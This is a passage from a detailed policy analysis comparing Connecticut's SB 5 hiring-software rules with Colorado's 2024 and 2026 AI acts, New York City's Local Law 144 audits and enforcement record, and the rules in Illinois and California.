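If a retailer sent the developer a credible report that ShelfRank had discriminated, the developer also had to disclose the risk within 90 days to the Attorney General and every other deployer it knew of. SB 5 has no similar requirement. A Connecticut employer that finds its screening software is biased can quietly stop using it, and the developer's other customers may never find out.

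The retailer would have had to notify applicants before the decision. If it rejected them, it would have had to state the principal reasons, including how far the AI had contributed and what data it had used. Applicants could have corrected wrong data and appealed, with review by a human if that was technically feasible. They could not have sued under the act, which only the Attorney General could enforce.

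A company also had a defence if it found a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, fixed it, and otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

### Why it never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 but wrote to the legislature urging it to "significantly improve" the act before it took effect on February 1, 2026, the National Law Review reports.

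In December 2024, BSA, a trade group for business software companies, sent the state a marked-up copy of the act (BSA, 2024). Its edits would have limited "high-risk" to systems that a company had specifically designed, or substantially modified, to make consequential decisions. Under that wording, software that only ranked applicants for a human recruiter might have fallen outside the act, and a general-purpose chatbot almost certainly would have.

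Legislators tried to amend the act in spring 2025 but couldn't agree. In a special session that August, they postponed its start to June 30, 2026. The company xAI then challenged the act in federal court, and Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1, 2026, the Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both this bill and the 2024 act.

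Connecticut's Senate settled the text of SB 5 on April 21, ten days before Colorado's replacement bill was introduced, and the House accepted that text on May 1. So although Lamont approved SB 5 thirteen days after Polis signed the Colorado bill, Connecticut was not following Colorado's lead. When Connecticut's legislators voted, Colorado's 2024 act was still law and due to take effect within weeks, and they chose to require less than that act did.

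The two 2026 acts share some wording. For example, both require a developer to supply information only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed its tool to "materially influence" a covered decision. The drafters probably read each other's work or borrowed from the same source.

### What the 2026 act requires

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) mostly requires notices and records and gives rights to people who receive an unfavourable decision. It drops the old law's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General. An analysis on Mondaq counts the programmes and assessments among the old law's "most burdensome requirements".

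The act covers the same fields as the old act except legal services. It calls automated decision tools "automated decision-making technology", which, as in SB 5, doesn't have to be AI. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that it gives more leeway than the old act to health care, insurance, lending and education. For instance, a Denver hospital has to follow the act when it hires nurses, but is mostly exempt when it uses software to decide on patients' care.

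The law covers a tool that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The tool's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying" or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

Under SB 5, an employer whose recruiter reads every application can argue that the scores didn't alter the outcome. That argument is weaker in Colorado, where the definition includes scoring and ranking as ways of affecting the outcome. Colorado's Attorney General may also adopt rules on when to presume material influence, while SB 5's hiring sections don't provide for rules.

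Colorado's act may be narrower than SB 5 in one respect. It excludes technology that answers consumers' questions or generates content for them in natural language, if nobody intended or marketed it for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids such use. SB 5 probably covers a recruiter who asks a general-purpose chatbot to pick the ten best résumés. Colorado's act might not apply to her employer, because the chatbot's usage policy forbade what she did.

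Before the decision, the deployer must give a clear and conspicuous notice that it uses a covered tool, with instructions for finding out more. It can do this with a prominent public posting or a link near the application form. The notice doesn't have to name the product or list the data.

Within 30 days of an adverse decision, the deployer has to send a plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role in it. It also has to explain how to request further details, including the tool's name, version and developer and the types and sources of data it used. The 2024 act required the principal reasons for the decision, but its replacement does not. For example, "Our software ranked your application, and we interviewed the people it ranked highest" describes the tool's role but doesn't explain why the applicant ranked low.

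A person can ask how to get her data and correct factual mistakes in it, but she can't demand a correction to an opinion, prediction or score. For example, she can correct a false record in ShelfRank that she was fired for theft, but she can't change the score of 31 out of 100 it gave her.

Under the replacement law, a rejected job applicant can also ask a person to reconsider the decision. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, and consider the relevant evidence, and may not simply default to the software's output. The 2024 act set less demanding standards for the review. But the deployer now has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the old test was technical feasibility. It is nearly always technically feasible for a person to read an application, but a retailer with 180 rejected applicants for one job could say that reviewing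 them all isn't commercially reasonable. If the position is already filled, it is also unclear what reconsideration would achieve.

For at least three years, developers and deployers have to keep the records needed to show compliance. For a deployer, the period runs from the date of each decision. These records make it possible to investigate long after the event. SB 5 places no such duty on Connecticut employers, so the evidence may be gone by the time the Attorney General asks about a missing notice.

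The act creates no new right to sue, but it requires courts hearing existing kinds of discrimination claims to divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the tool in a way the developer had intended, marketed or agreed to.

The act also voids contract clauses that make one side pay for the other side's discrimination. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds ShelfRank's developer 70% at fault because the tool marked down older people. If the contract said the retailer would cover all discrimination claims, that clause is void and the developer must pay its $70,000 share, though it may still insure itself. A clause protecting the developer can be valid if the retailer used the tool in a way the developer never intended and the developer had supplied the required documents.

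This may turn out to be the act's most important provision. It gives developers, who are in the best position to test for bias, a financial incentive they can't sign away, though it doesn't require anyone to test. SB 435, the stricter Connecticut bill, had a comparable rule, but SB 5 does not. ShelfRank's developer could therefore try to make the New Haven retailer cover the whole cost, and a small retailer may have little power to refuse.

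Only Colorado's Attorney General can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he generally has to give a company 60 days to cure a violation if he thinks a cure is possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. SB 5 is tougher on this point because Connecticut's Attorney General can choose whether to offer a cure, and can't offer one for violations after 2027.

Colorado's legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Connecticut estimated that SB 5 would need seven people. Those seven also have to cover chatbots, subscriptions and AI-generated media, but 0.4 of an employee still seems too little to police hiring, lending, housing and education across Colorado.

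### The rules Colorado left to its Attorney General

The act requires the Attorney General to adopt two sets of rules by January 1, 2027. One has to clarify what a deployer must disclose after an adverse decision, and may include examples for particular sectors. The other has to clarify the rights to correction and human review. The legislature made these two requirements effective on signing so that the work could start at once. Starting January 1, 2027, the Attorney General may also write rules on the meaning of "materially influence". The act calls for public notice, written comments and at least one hearing.

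The Attorney General's rules are due the day the act starts to apply to decisions, so companies may have no time between the final rules and their first duties. They can prepare the basic notice from the statute alone, but designing a review process will be harder until they know what the Attorney General considers "commercially reasonable." A strict or lenient rule on that phrase would considerably change the value of the right to review.

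xAI's lawsuit could delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### The four texts side by side

The comparison includes Connecticut's SB 2 to show what the state's legislators had considered. The bill changed a great deal in 2025, so the table uses "committee only" to mark duties that were in the April version, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's summary, but that the Senate removed in May.

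| Duty | SB 2 (2025) | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 | SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Jobs, education, credit, housing and others | Eight fields | Seven fields | Jobs only |
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Committee only | Yes | No | No |
| Risk-management programme | Committee only | Yes | No | No |
| Impact assessment by private companies | Committee only | Yes, repeated yearly | No | No |
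| Report discrimination to the Attorney General | Committee only, by developers, if it affected at least 1,000 people | Yes, by developers and deployers | No | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a posted notice is enough | Yes, in writing, with six items |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons | Principal reasons | The tool's role, within 30 days | No |
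| Correction of wrong data | Yes | Yes | Yes, on request | No |
| Review by a human | On appeal, if the decision rested on wrong data | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable | No |
| Record-keeping | Committee only | Three years, for impact assessments | Three years | No |
| Lawsuits by the people affected | No | No | No | No |

Connecticut's unions asked most often for a private right of action at the March hearing. As the last row shows, none of these laws or bills, including SB 5 and Colorado's, would have provided one for breaches of its own duties.

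The enacted hiring sections of SB 5 do not include explanations of adverse decisions, correction rights or an appeal with human review. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* says SB 5 provides all three, with human review where technically feasible. Those rights are close to the ones in Colorado's 2024 act, so commentary like this makes SB 5 look much stronger than it is.

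### How far SB 5 falls short of each

SB 5's hiring rules are clearly weaker than Colorado's 2024 act. They include none of the act's duties to look for discrimination and none of the rights it would have given applicants after a rejection. SB 5's rules on automated decisions also leave out the seven other fields the act covered, including housing, so they don't apply if a landlord in Hartford uses software to turn down a tenant.

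Connecticut retreated from SB 2 in two stages. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, the version that the Senate passed in May 2025 had lost its risk mandate but still covered several fields and required reasons, correction and a limited appeal after a decision. The amendment also removed every exemption except the one for health privacy law, so more businesses would have had to make disclosures, according to CBIA's *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025). SB 5 then dropped those rights and every field except employment.

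Senator Maroney had also drafted a compromise in 2025, which the Connecticut General Assembly printed as amendment LCO 8464. It would have made the risk programme and impact assessment optional, but given some legal protection to companies that did them. In a lawsuit over algorithmic discrimination under the trade practices statute, a court could not have awarded punitive damages against a company that had done the assessments, met the rest of a long list of conditions, and not been grossly negligent or worse. The Senate adopted a different amendment. SB 5 similarly rewards anti-bias testing without requiring it, but it only lets a court consider the testing as evidence, whereas Maroney's draft would have ruled out punitive damages.

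The comparison with Colorado's 2026 act is less one-sided. For example, a records company might have confused the applicant ranked 140th of 200 with someone who was fired for theft.

In New Haven, SB 5 gives her only the advance notice, which mentions outside employment records but doesn't reveal the error.

A job applicant in Denver may see only a link saying that a retailer uses software to help choose whom to interview. If she is rejected, the retailer tells her within 30 days what part the software played. She can then ask where the data came from, correct any mistakes and request a human review. Even if the job has been filled by then, the retailer won't use the incorrect data the next time she applies there.

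Most people would probably prefer Colorado's rights, because they apply after an adverse decision, when an applicant has a reason to use them. Few applicants will investigate a data source before anything has gone wrong. The notice under Connecticut's SB 5 is more useful to people looking for patterns, such as journalists and lawyers, because every applicant learns the product's name, including those who get the job. In Colorado, only applicants who receive an adverse decision are entitled to the name, and they have to ask for it.

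Colorado's act may also reach more decisions about people who already have jobs. SB 5 excludes scheduling and productivity monitoring. Colorado's act excludes routine scheduling only where it doesn't materially influence things such as pay. If software cut a cashier's hours from 38 a week to 12, she could argue in Colorado that this was a decision about her compensation. Colorado's act doesn't exclude productivity monitoring, so a warehouse that dismissed its slowest packers on a program's recommendation would have more trouble avoiding that act than SB 5.

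Colorado's rules also start sooner, on January 1, 2027, nine months before SB 5's notices.

Outside automated decisions, SB 5 covers subjects that neither Colorado act does, including companion chatbots and their use by children, whistleblowers at AI developers, the origin of AI-generated media and AI-related layoffs. This doesn't prove that Connecticut regulates AI more strictly overall, because Colorado could have dealt with some of these subjects in other laws, as it did with social media warnings. The new chatbot rules are worth having, but they don't help the rejected applicant, and the two kinds of protection can't sensibly be weighed against each other.

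### Comparing SB 5 with a law that never applied

Defenders of SB 5 could object that Colorado's 2024 act is an unfair baseline because it was never applied to real companies, so it may look more protective than it would have been in practice. Nobody in Colorado ever received a notice or won an appeal under it, and its impact assessments might have become a formality. The governor wanted the act changed from the day he signed it, and its sponsor later sponsored its replacement.

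The objection is right if "retreat" means a loss of existing protection, because Connecticut residents lost none when SB 5 passed. Before the law, employers in the state could generally screen applicants with software without disclosing it, and from October 2027 they will have to disclose it. SB 5 is therefore a modest improvement for applicants over the law that previously applied in Connecticut.

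People who call SB 5 a retreat mostly mean that legislators lowered their aims, and that claim doesn't depend on whether Colorado's older law took effect. Connecticut's Senate had passed a similar duty of care in 2024. Colorado abandoned its act under pressure from industry, a governor and a lawsuit, before anyone could see whether the assessments worked. This is good evidence that a broad risk mandate is hard to keep in force politically, but hardly any evidence about whether such a mandate would reduce discrimination.

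The 2026 act doesn't raise the same problem, since it is still law and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It is also a harder comparison for SB 5's defenders, who can argue that impact assessments asked too much of employers but can't easily argue that about a right to correct a false theft record. Colorado kept that right in the 2026 act, which its legislature passed in nine days with the governor's support.

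### Where impact assessments survive in Connecticut

SB 5 requires impact assessments from state agencies that acquire AI. Connecticut's Data Privacy Act, a 2022 law that gives people rights over the data companies hold about them, also requires impact assessments. That act regulates profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their reliability, health or finances.

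The act lets people opt out of some profiling. In spring 2025 this right covered only profiling that furthered "solely automated decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects, as the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research noted in its analysis of SB 2. A company could therefore avoid the opt-out by having an employee approve each result and saying that the decision wasn't solely automated. Amendments passed later that year removed the word "solely", effective July 2026. They also require companies to write an impact assessment when they use profiling to make such decisions, if the profiling begins in August 2026 or later. The assessment must consider foreseeable harm and the steps taken against it, much like the one in SB 2.

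Connecticut adopted a version of SB 2's impact assessments in a privacy law that attracted much less attention, so the state has not entirely abandoned risk mandates for private companies.

However, the assessments don't cover hiring. The Data Privacy Act's definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context, and the act also exempts data about job applicants and employees that a company collects and uses for employment purposes. A large property company that uses software to score would-be tenants may have to assess the software for harm and let them opt out, but it has neither duty under the act when it scores applicants for a caretaker's job.

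Colorado had the same problem. Its privacy act also excludes people acting in an employment context, and its 2026 act relies on the privacy act for the right to correct data. The drafters therefore provided that the exclusion doesn't apply to corrections after an automated decision. SB 5 takes its definition of personal data from Connecticut's Data Privacy Act but gives applicants none of that act's rights. Connecticut could extend the existing assessments to hiring by lifting its own exclusion for that purpose, which would be a much smaller change than bringing back SB 2.

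## Hiring rules in New York City, Illinois and California, and what they have changed

Colorado's 2024 act never applied to any employer, so the best evidence on whether audits and notices change employers' behavior comes from New York City. Its Local Law 144 requires both, and the city has enforced it since July 2023. The law seems to have changed little. Few employers have published an audit, and researchers can't tell whether the law has reduced discrimination. Illinois and California rely more on discrimination law, which they have extended to software, but their rules are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects.

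### Which tools New York City covers

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers machine-learning and similar software that screens people for a job or a promotion by giving them a score, ranking, recommendation or the like. The law's term is "automated employment decision tool". The output must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly in its rules. An employer meets the test only if it:

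- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's judgement.

If a Brooklyn retailer gives ShelfRank's score 40% of the weight, a manager's reading of the application 30% and a work sample 30%, the law applies. It no longer applies if the retailer weights all three equally, even though the software and the applicants are the same. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that two employers with identical software can have different duties, depending entirely on how each describes its hiring process.

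SB 5's test is broader than New York's because it covers a score that meaningfully alters the outcome, as one with a third of the weight often will. SB 5 also covers software that applies fixed rules, whereas New York's law requires that the computer at least partly determine which inputs matter and how much. Mintz's law firm alert *Connecticut is the Latest State to Pass AI Legislation Impacting Employers* notes that SB 5 covers more kinds of decision, including discipline and dismissal.

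### What the audit measures

An employer in New York City may not use a covered tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't have a job with, or a financial interest in, the employer or the vendor.

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who move forward. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. If 200 men and 200 women apply and the tool selects 60 men and 40 women, the selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 20% ÷ 30% ≈ 0.67.

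Federal agencies have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool gets 0.67 for women has to publish the figure but can keep using the tool under this law. A woman rejected by the tool could still bring a discrimination claim under other laws, and the published figure would help her.

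The auditor has to calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, get their own figure. The law doesn't require tests for age or disability, so a 58-year-old applicant who suspects that ShelfRank marks down long careers couldn't use a New York audit to check.

Many tools score applicants but leave the selection to the employer. For these the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with who gets an interview. Suppose ShelfRank scores 200 men and 200 women, and the retailer interviews the top 20:

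| | Men | Women | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median score | 104 of 200 (52%) | 96 of 200 (48%) | 0.92 |
| In the top 20 | 15 of 200 (7.5%) | 5 of 200 (2.5%) | 0.33 |

The city's rules require only the figures in the first row, so the tool would look fair in the audit even though men would be three times as likely as women to get an interview.

The auditor normally has to use records of real applicants, but can pool records from several employers that use the same tool. A vendor can therefore arrange one audit for many customers, though a bad result at one employer may not show up in the pooled figures. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant result, the auditor may use test data instead.

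### What employers have to publish and tell candidates

The employer must post a summary of the audit in the employment section of its website and keep it there for at least six months after last using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least 10 business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on the website is enough, and it doesn't have to name the product. SB 5 requires the notice to name the product but sets no minimum notice period.

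The New York notice must also explain how to request an alternative selection process. Under the department's rules, the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as one on disability, requires it to accommodate the candidate. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes this as a right to opt out, which overstates what candidates are entitled to.

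The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using a tool unlawfully counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 for each of 365 days). They add that the law doesn't make clear whether to count violations by system, by applicant or by job posting, which SB 5 also leaves open.

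### Few employers post audits

In autumn 2023, four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search online for audits and notices, as a job seeker might. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5%) had posted an audit and 12 (4%) a notice.

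The sample over-represents professional jobs because the researchers drew it at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell graduates. The list also included employers that the researchers already knew had posted audits, which would push the count up. But the students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. The figures are also three years old. Still, 5% is very low for software that surveys find to be widespread.

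The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, or might give its scores too little weight for the law to apply. Outsiders can't tell either kind of employer from one that ignores the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

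The researchers also emailed the employers, and 26 replied. Twenty-three said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used these tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is the study's clearest case of the law changing what an employer did, and the employer dropped the software there instead of making it fairer.

### What the posted audits contain

In a larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched periodically for more than a year and analysed all 116 audits they could find and preserve from July 2023 to early November 2024, which appeared in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies.

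Much of the difference between the two studies' results comes from what they counted. The earlier study counted individual impact ratios and found that only nine of 386 were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues counted audits and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. An audit that covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and every combination of them contains 23 ratios, and one low ratio is enough to put it among the 53%. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, either alone or combined with sex.

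If 53% of the published audits contain a low ratio, employers evidently don't hide every bad result, though how many they do hide is unknown. Wright and colleagues had suspected that employers publish only flattering audits. Auditors had said in interviews that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8. Employers have a reason to withhold bad ratios, since they are useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue.

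The larger problem is that many of the audits are poor tests. In 83% of them, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the rules require only a count of these people. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. If *s* people from a group were selected out of *a* applicants, and the auditor doesn't know the group of another *x* applicants, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere between

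*s* / (*a* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*a* + *x*).

The lower figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool rejected them all, and the higher one that it selected them all. If 100 applicants of unknown sex are added to the example of 200 women, of whom the tool selected 40, the women's selection rate could be from 40/300 (13%) to 140/300 (47%). Compared with the men's 30%, that gives an impact ratio between 0.44 and 1.56, so the published 0.67 doesn't show whether the tool selected women at a lower or higher rate than men.

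These are extreme assumptions, as the researchers acknowledge. Under them, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. If the unknown applicants instead had the same mix of groups as the others, the share would drop to 28%.

In some other audits, the auditors filled their test data with randomly generated scores, which can't show how the real tool treats people. Several employers posted what seemed to be the same results for the same vendor's tools, so a reader couldn't tell how much of the data came from each employer. In 86% of audits, the researchers couldn't find the date when the employer first used the tool, though the law requires it.

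They also looked for 2024 follow-up reports to the 25 from 2023 and found 13. The other employers may have broken the rule on yearly audits, but they may also have stopped using the tool or posted the new report where the researchers couldn't find it.

Some vendors and auditors still made sweeping claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". A weak audit can therefore do some harm if it reassures employers who would otherwise have examined the software more closely.

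### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few, perhaps because complaints weren't getting through. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was advised to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

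The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, including with the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. All 32 came from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published audits. The department had therefore checked companies that were at least trying to comply, and not the far larger number with no audit on their websites.

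The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, consult the city's technology office, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It cited limited resources and a lack of evidence of widespread non-compliance, but the second reason is weak because the department had hardly looked for such evidence.

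Timko and Schmidt expect more structured enforcement, but they work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. In August 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) still described tighter enforcement as something that could come quickly if the department kept its promises, and warned employers not to assume that little enforcement meant low risk.

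The New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect hiring and work in the city's own government. The study doesn't cover private employers, and the law sets no deadline for finishing it.

### A loose definition or weak enforcement?

The small number of audits could be due to a loose definition, which lets employers lawfully stay outside the law, or to weak enforcement, which lets covered employers ignore it. Rewriting the definition could help only with the first problem, and adding inspectors only with the second.

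Of 26 employers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which is the best evidence that its definition is at fault. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered. The 17 potential problems at companies that had posted audits are the best evidence that enforcement is at fault. Most of these companies had presumably accepted that the law applied to them, so the definition doesn't explain their mistakes.

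For employers that have posted nothing, outsiders can't tell which of the two causes applies. Someone would have to ask each employer what software it uses and how much weight it gives to the scores. Wright and colleagues thought the department had no power to investigate on its own initiative, but Timko and Schmidt write that the law allows proactive enforcement and that the department rarely attempts it. If Timko and Schmidt are right, the department could have obtained this information from employers.

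The vague definition probably accounts for many of the employers that posted nothing, and weak enforcement for the poor quality of what others did post. The two problems also make each other worse, since an employer that interprets the definition in its own favour takes little risk if nobody checks.

This record is discouraging for the Connecticut unions that want mandatory audits, but it doesn't show that audits can't work. SB 435, the stricter bill that failed in Connecticut, would have avoided several of New York City's mistakes, though at a higher cost. The state would have received every result instead of having to search websites for them, and a bad result would have had consequences.

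### Whether notices change what people do

A notice can change an applicant's behaviour only if she sees it, and in New York she often wouldn't. The Cornell students, who had trained for the task, clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and usually found neither. Fewer than a third of the documents they identified as audit reports were actually audit reports. Only three notices mentioned what types of data the software used. Applicants should be more likely to see the notice under SB 5, because each one gets it in writing without having to look for it.

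Applicants may not read a notice or benefit from it. Wright and colleagues summarise older research on disclosure in other fields, which found that it helps some people in some circumstances and can backfire. In one study, statements that an employer welcomed minority applicants made those applicants less likely to apply. Another estimated that reading all the privacy policies a person encounters online would take hundreds of hours a year. None of this research tested notices about hiring software, so it is only a reason for caution about whether they help.

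Local Law 144 seems intended to steer job seekers away from employers with biased tools so that those employers buy better ones. But someone who needs a job will probably still apply after reading a notice that software will score her application, if the other employers in her field use similar software. Neither study of the New York law followed applicants to see what they did or measured whether employers changed their tools after an audit.

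The published audits have been more useful to researchers, who studied them and found that they were poor. The city and the Comptroller then used the researchers' lists. This may be the most realistic way for disclosure to work, but it requires the information to be public.

### Illinois bans the effect

Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 1, 2026, amends the state's Human Rights Act to prohibit employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. It also forbids using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group, since where people live often reveals their race. The law doesn't require an audit. It covers recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and other terms of employment, and applies to any employer with at least one employee in Illinois for 20 weeks of the year.

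Illinois's ban covers discriminatory results, so a worker doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. If a tool selects 30% of men and 20% of women, a New York City employer has to publish the ratio of 0.67. An Illinois employer doesn't have to calculate the ratio but might be liable for the gap, though it could dispute that the gap amounts to discrimination. This risk of liability gives employers a stronger reason to test their tools than SB 5 does, but the Illinois ban doesn't specify how to test them.

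Illinois's definition of AI is also broad. *Illinois Proposes Rules on AI in Employment State Law* (Gage, Evans and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as covering any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. The output doesn't have to outweigh other factors, so a Chicago employer can't avoid the law by giving the score a third of the weight, as a New York City employer can.

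Employers must also give notice when they use AI for these purposes. The statute leaves the details, including when and how to give notice, to the Illinois Department of Human Rights, as the National Law Review explains. The department announced proposed rules on May 15, 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence in Employment*, 2026). They would have required employers to explain how they were using the technology and what kinds of data went into decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

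The department withdrew the proposal on June 2, eight days before the public hearing, according to Burke Warren's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Withdraws Proposed AI in Employment Rules*. The law firm Seyfarth reports that the department gave no new timetable and said it needed to keep working with other state agencies.

The duty remains in force, so employers in Illinois have had to give notice since January without official guidance on what to put in it. It also isn't entirely clear who should get the notice. The statute refers to notifying employees, while the proposed rules included job applicants, so an employer that uses AI to hire would be wise to notify both. SB 5 avoids the uncertainty about content by listing the six items in the act.

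The Illinois law differs most from SB 5 in who can enforce it. In Illinois, both a discriminatory effect and a missing notice are civil rights violations. A person affected by either can file a charge with the department and then sue the employer under the Human Rights Act's usual procedure. Under SB 5, only the Attorney General can act on a missing notice.

Illinois also passed an AI auditing law in 2026, but it isn't about hiring. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6. It requires large AI companies to develop frameworks for reducing risk and to undergo independent audits every year, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes it as modelled on similar bills in California and New York. The act doesn't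 require an audit from an Illinois employer that screens résumés with bought software.

Miletich's *Illinois civil rights safeguard bill awaits Pritzker's signature* reports that a separate bill, awaiting his signature in mid-July, would add disparate impact standards to the Human Rights Act generally. HB 3773 already prohibits discriminatory effects from AI and doesn't depend on that bill.

HB 3773 has been in force for less than a year, and discrimination cases usually take longer than that. It is too early to know whether the threat of lawsuits makes Illinois employers test their tools or stop using them.

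### California's two sets of rules

California regulates automated hiring through two agencies, and neither requires a published bias audit.

The Civil Rights Council's regulations, in force since October 1, 2025, apply California's employment discrimination law to automated systems. An employer may not use a system that discriminates against a protected group, even if the system only helps a person decide. The rules also clarify that a vendor that screens applicants for an employer can count as the employer's agent. Employers must keep relevant records, including data from the system, for four years. As with other discrimination claims, the applicant can complain to the state and then sue.

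Under California's rules, as under SB 5, anti-bias testing is voluntary but can count as evidence in a discrimination claim. California also makes a lack of testing relevant, which SB 5 doesn't mention, so an employer that has never tested its hiring software for bias faces more legal risk there than in Connecticut.

The second set comes from the state's privacy agency. Its duties on automated decisions begin on January 1, 2027, and apply to businesses whose revenue or volume of personal data exceeds certain thresholds. A business that uses technology to make a significant decision, such as whom to hire, will have to notify people beforehand, let them opt out in some cases, and explain on request how it used the technology in a decision about them. It will also have to complete a risk assessment, by the end of 2027 for many existing uses.

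The opt-out has large exceptions for employers. One applies if rejected applicants can appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. Another applies if the employer uses the tool only to judge how well someone would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer that relies on the second exception needs some basis for believing its tool doesn't discriminate, which is another indirect reason to test the tool.

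The privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. A retailer whose software rejects all but the top 20 of 200 applicants would be covered, but it could avoid the rules by having a recruiter review all 200 applications in this way.

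This seems similar to New York's loophole, because an employer can avoid the rules by changing its process. But it is better for applicants if the review is genuine, because a person then makes the decision on each of them. If the recruiter merely clicks through 180 rejections in ten minutes, the employer hasn't met the conditions, but someone would have to discover that. The privacy agency and the state's Attorney General enforce these rules, and applicants can't sue under them.

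Moore & Van Allen place SB 5 closer to Colorado's 2026 act and California's rules than to New York City's law. That is right about audits, but SB 5 doesn't require employers to offer an opt-out, give an explanation on request or conduct a risk assessment, so it resembles the rules from California's privacy agency mostly in requiring notice.

### What carries over to SB 5

Connecticut will probably see some null compliance too, because employers there, as in New York, decide for themselves whether their software meets a vague definition. SB 5 will cover many tools that New York's definition misses, but an applicant in Hartford who receives no notice won't know whether the employer uses no software, considers its software too minor to mention, or is breaking the law.

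Compliance with SB 5 will also be harder to study. New York employers post their audits, and often their notices, on websites, so the Cornell students could look for them without applying for jobs. SB 5's notices go to individual applicants and employees. A researcher or journalist would have to collect them from recipients or apply for jobs, so poor compliance may go unnoticed for years.

That leaves much to the Attorney General, the only official who can enforce the notice rules. New York also relied mainly on a single agency, which refused to look for violations without complaints while its own hotline was sending complaints elsewhere. If Connecticut also waits for complaints, with seven new staff for several sets of rules, employers will have little reason to fear a case. Before the notices begin in October 2027, the state could cheaply avoid the worst of this by publishing a complaint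 form that mentions hiring software, making test complaints to see where they go, and asking a few dozen large employers in writing what tools they use.

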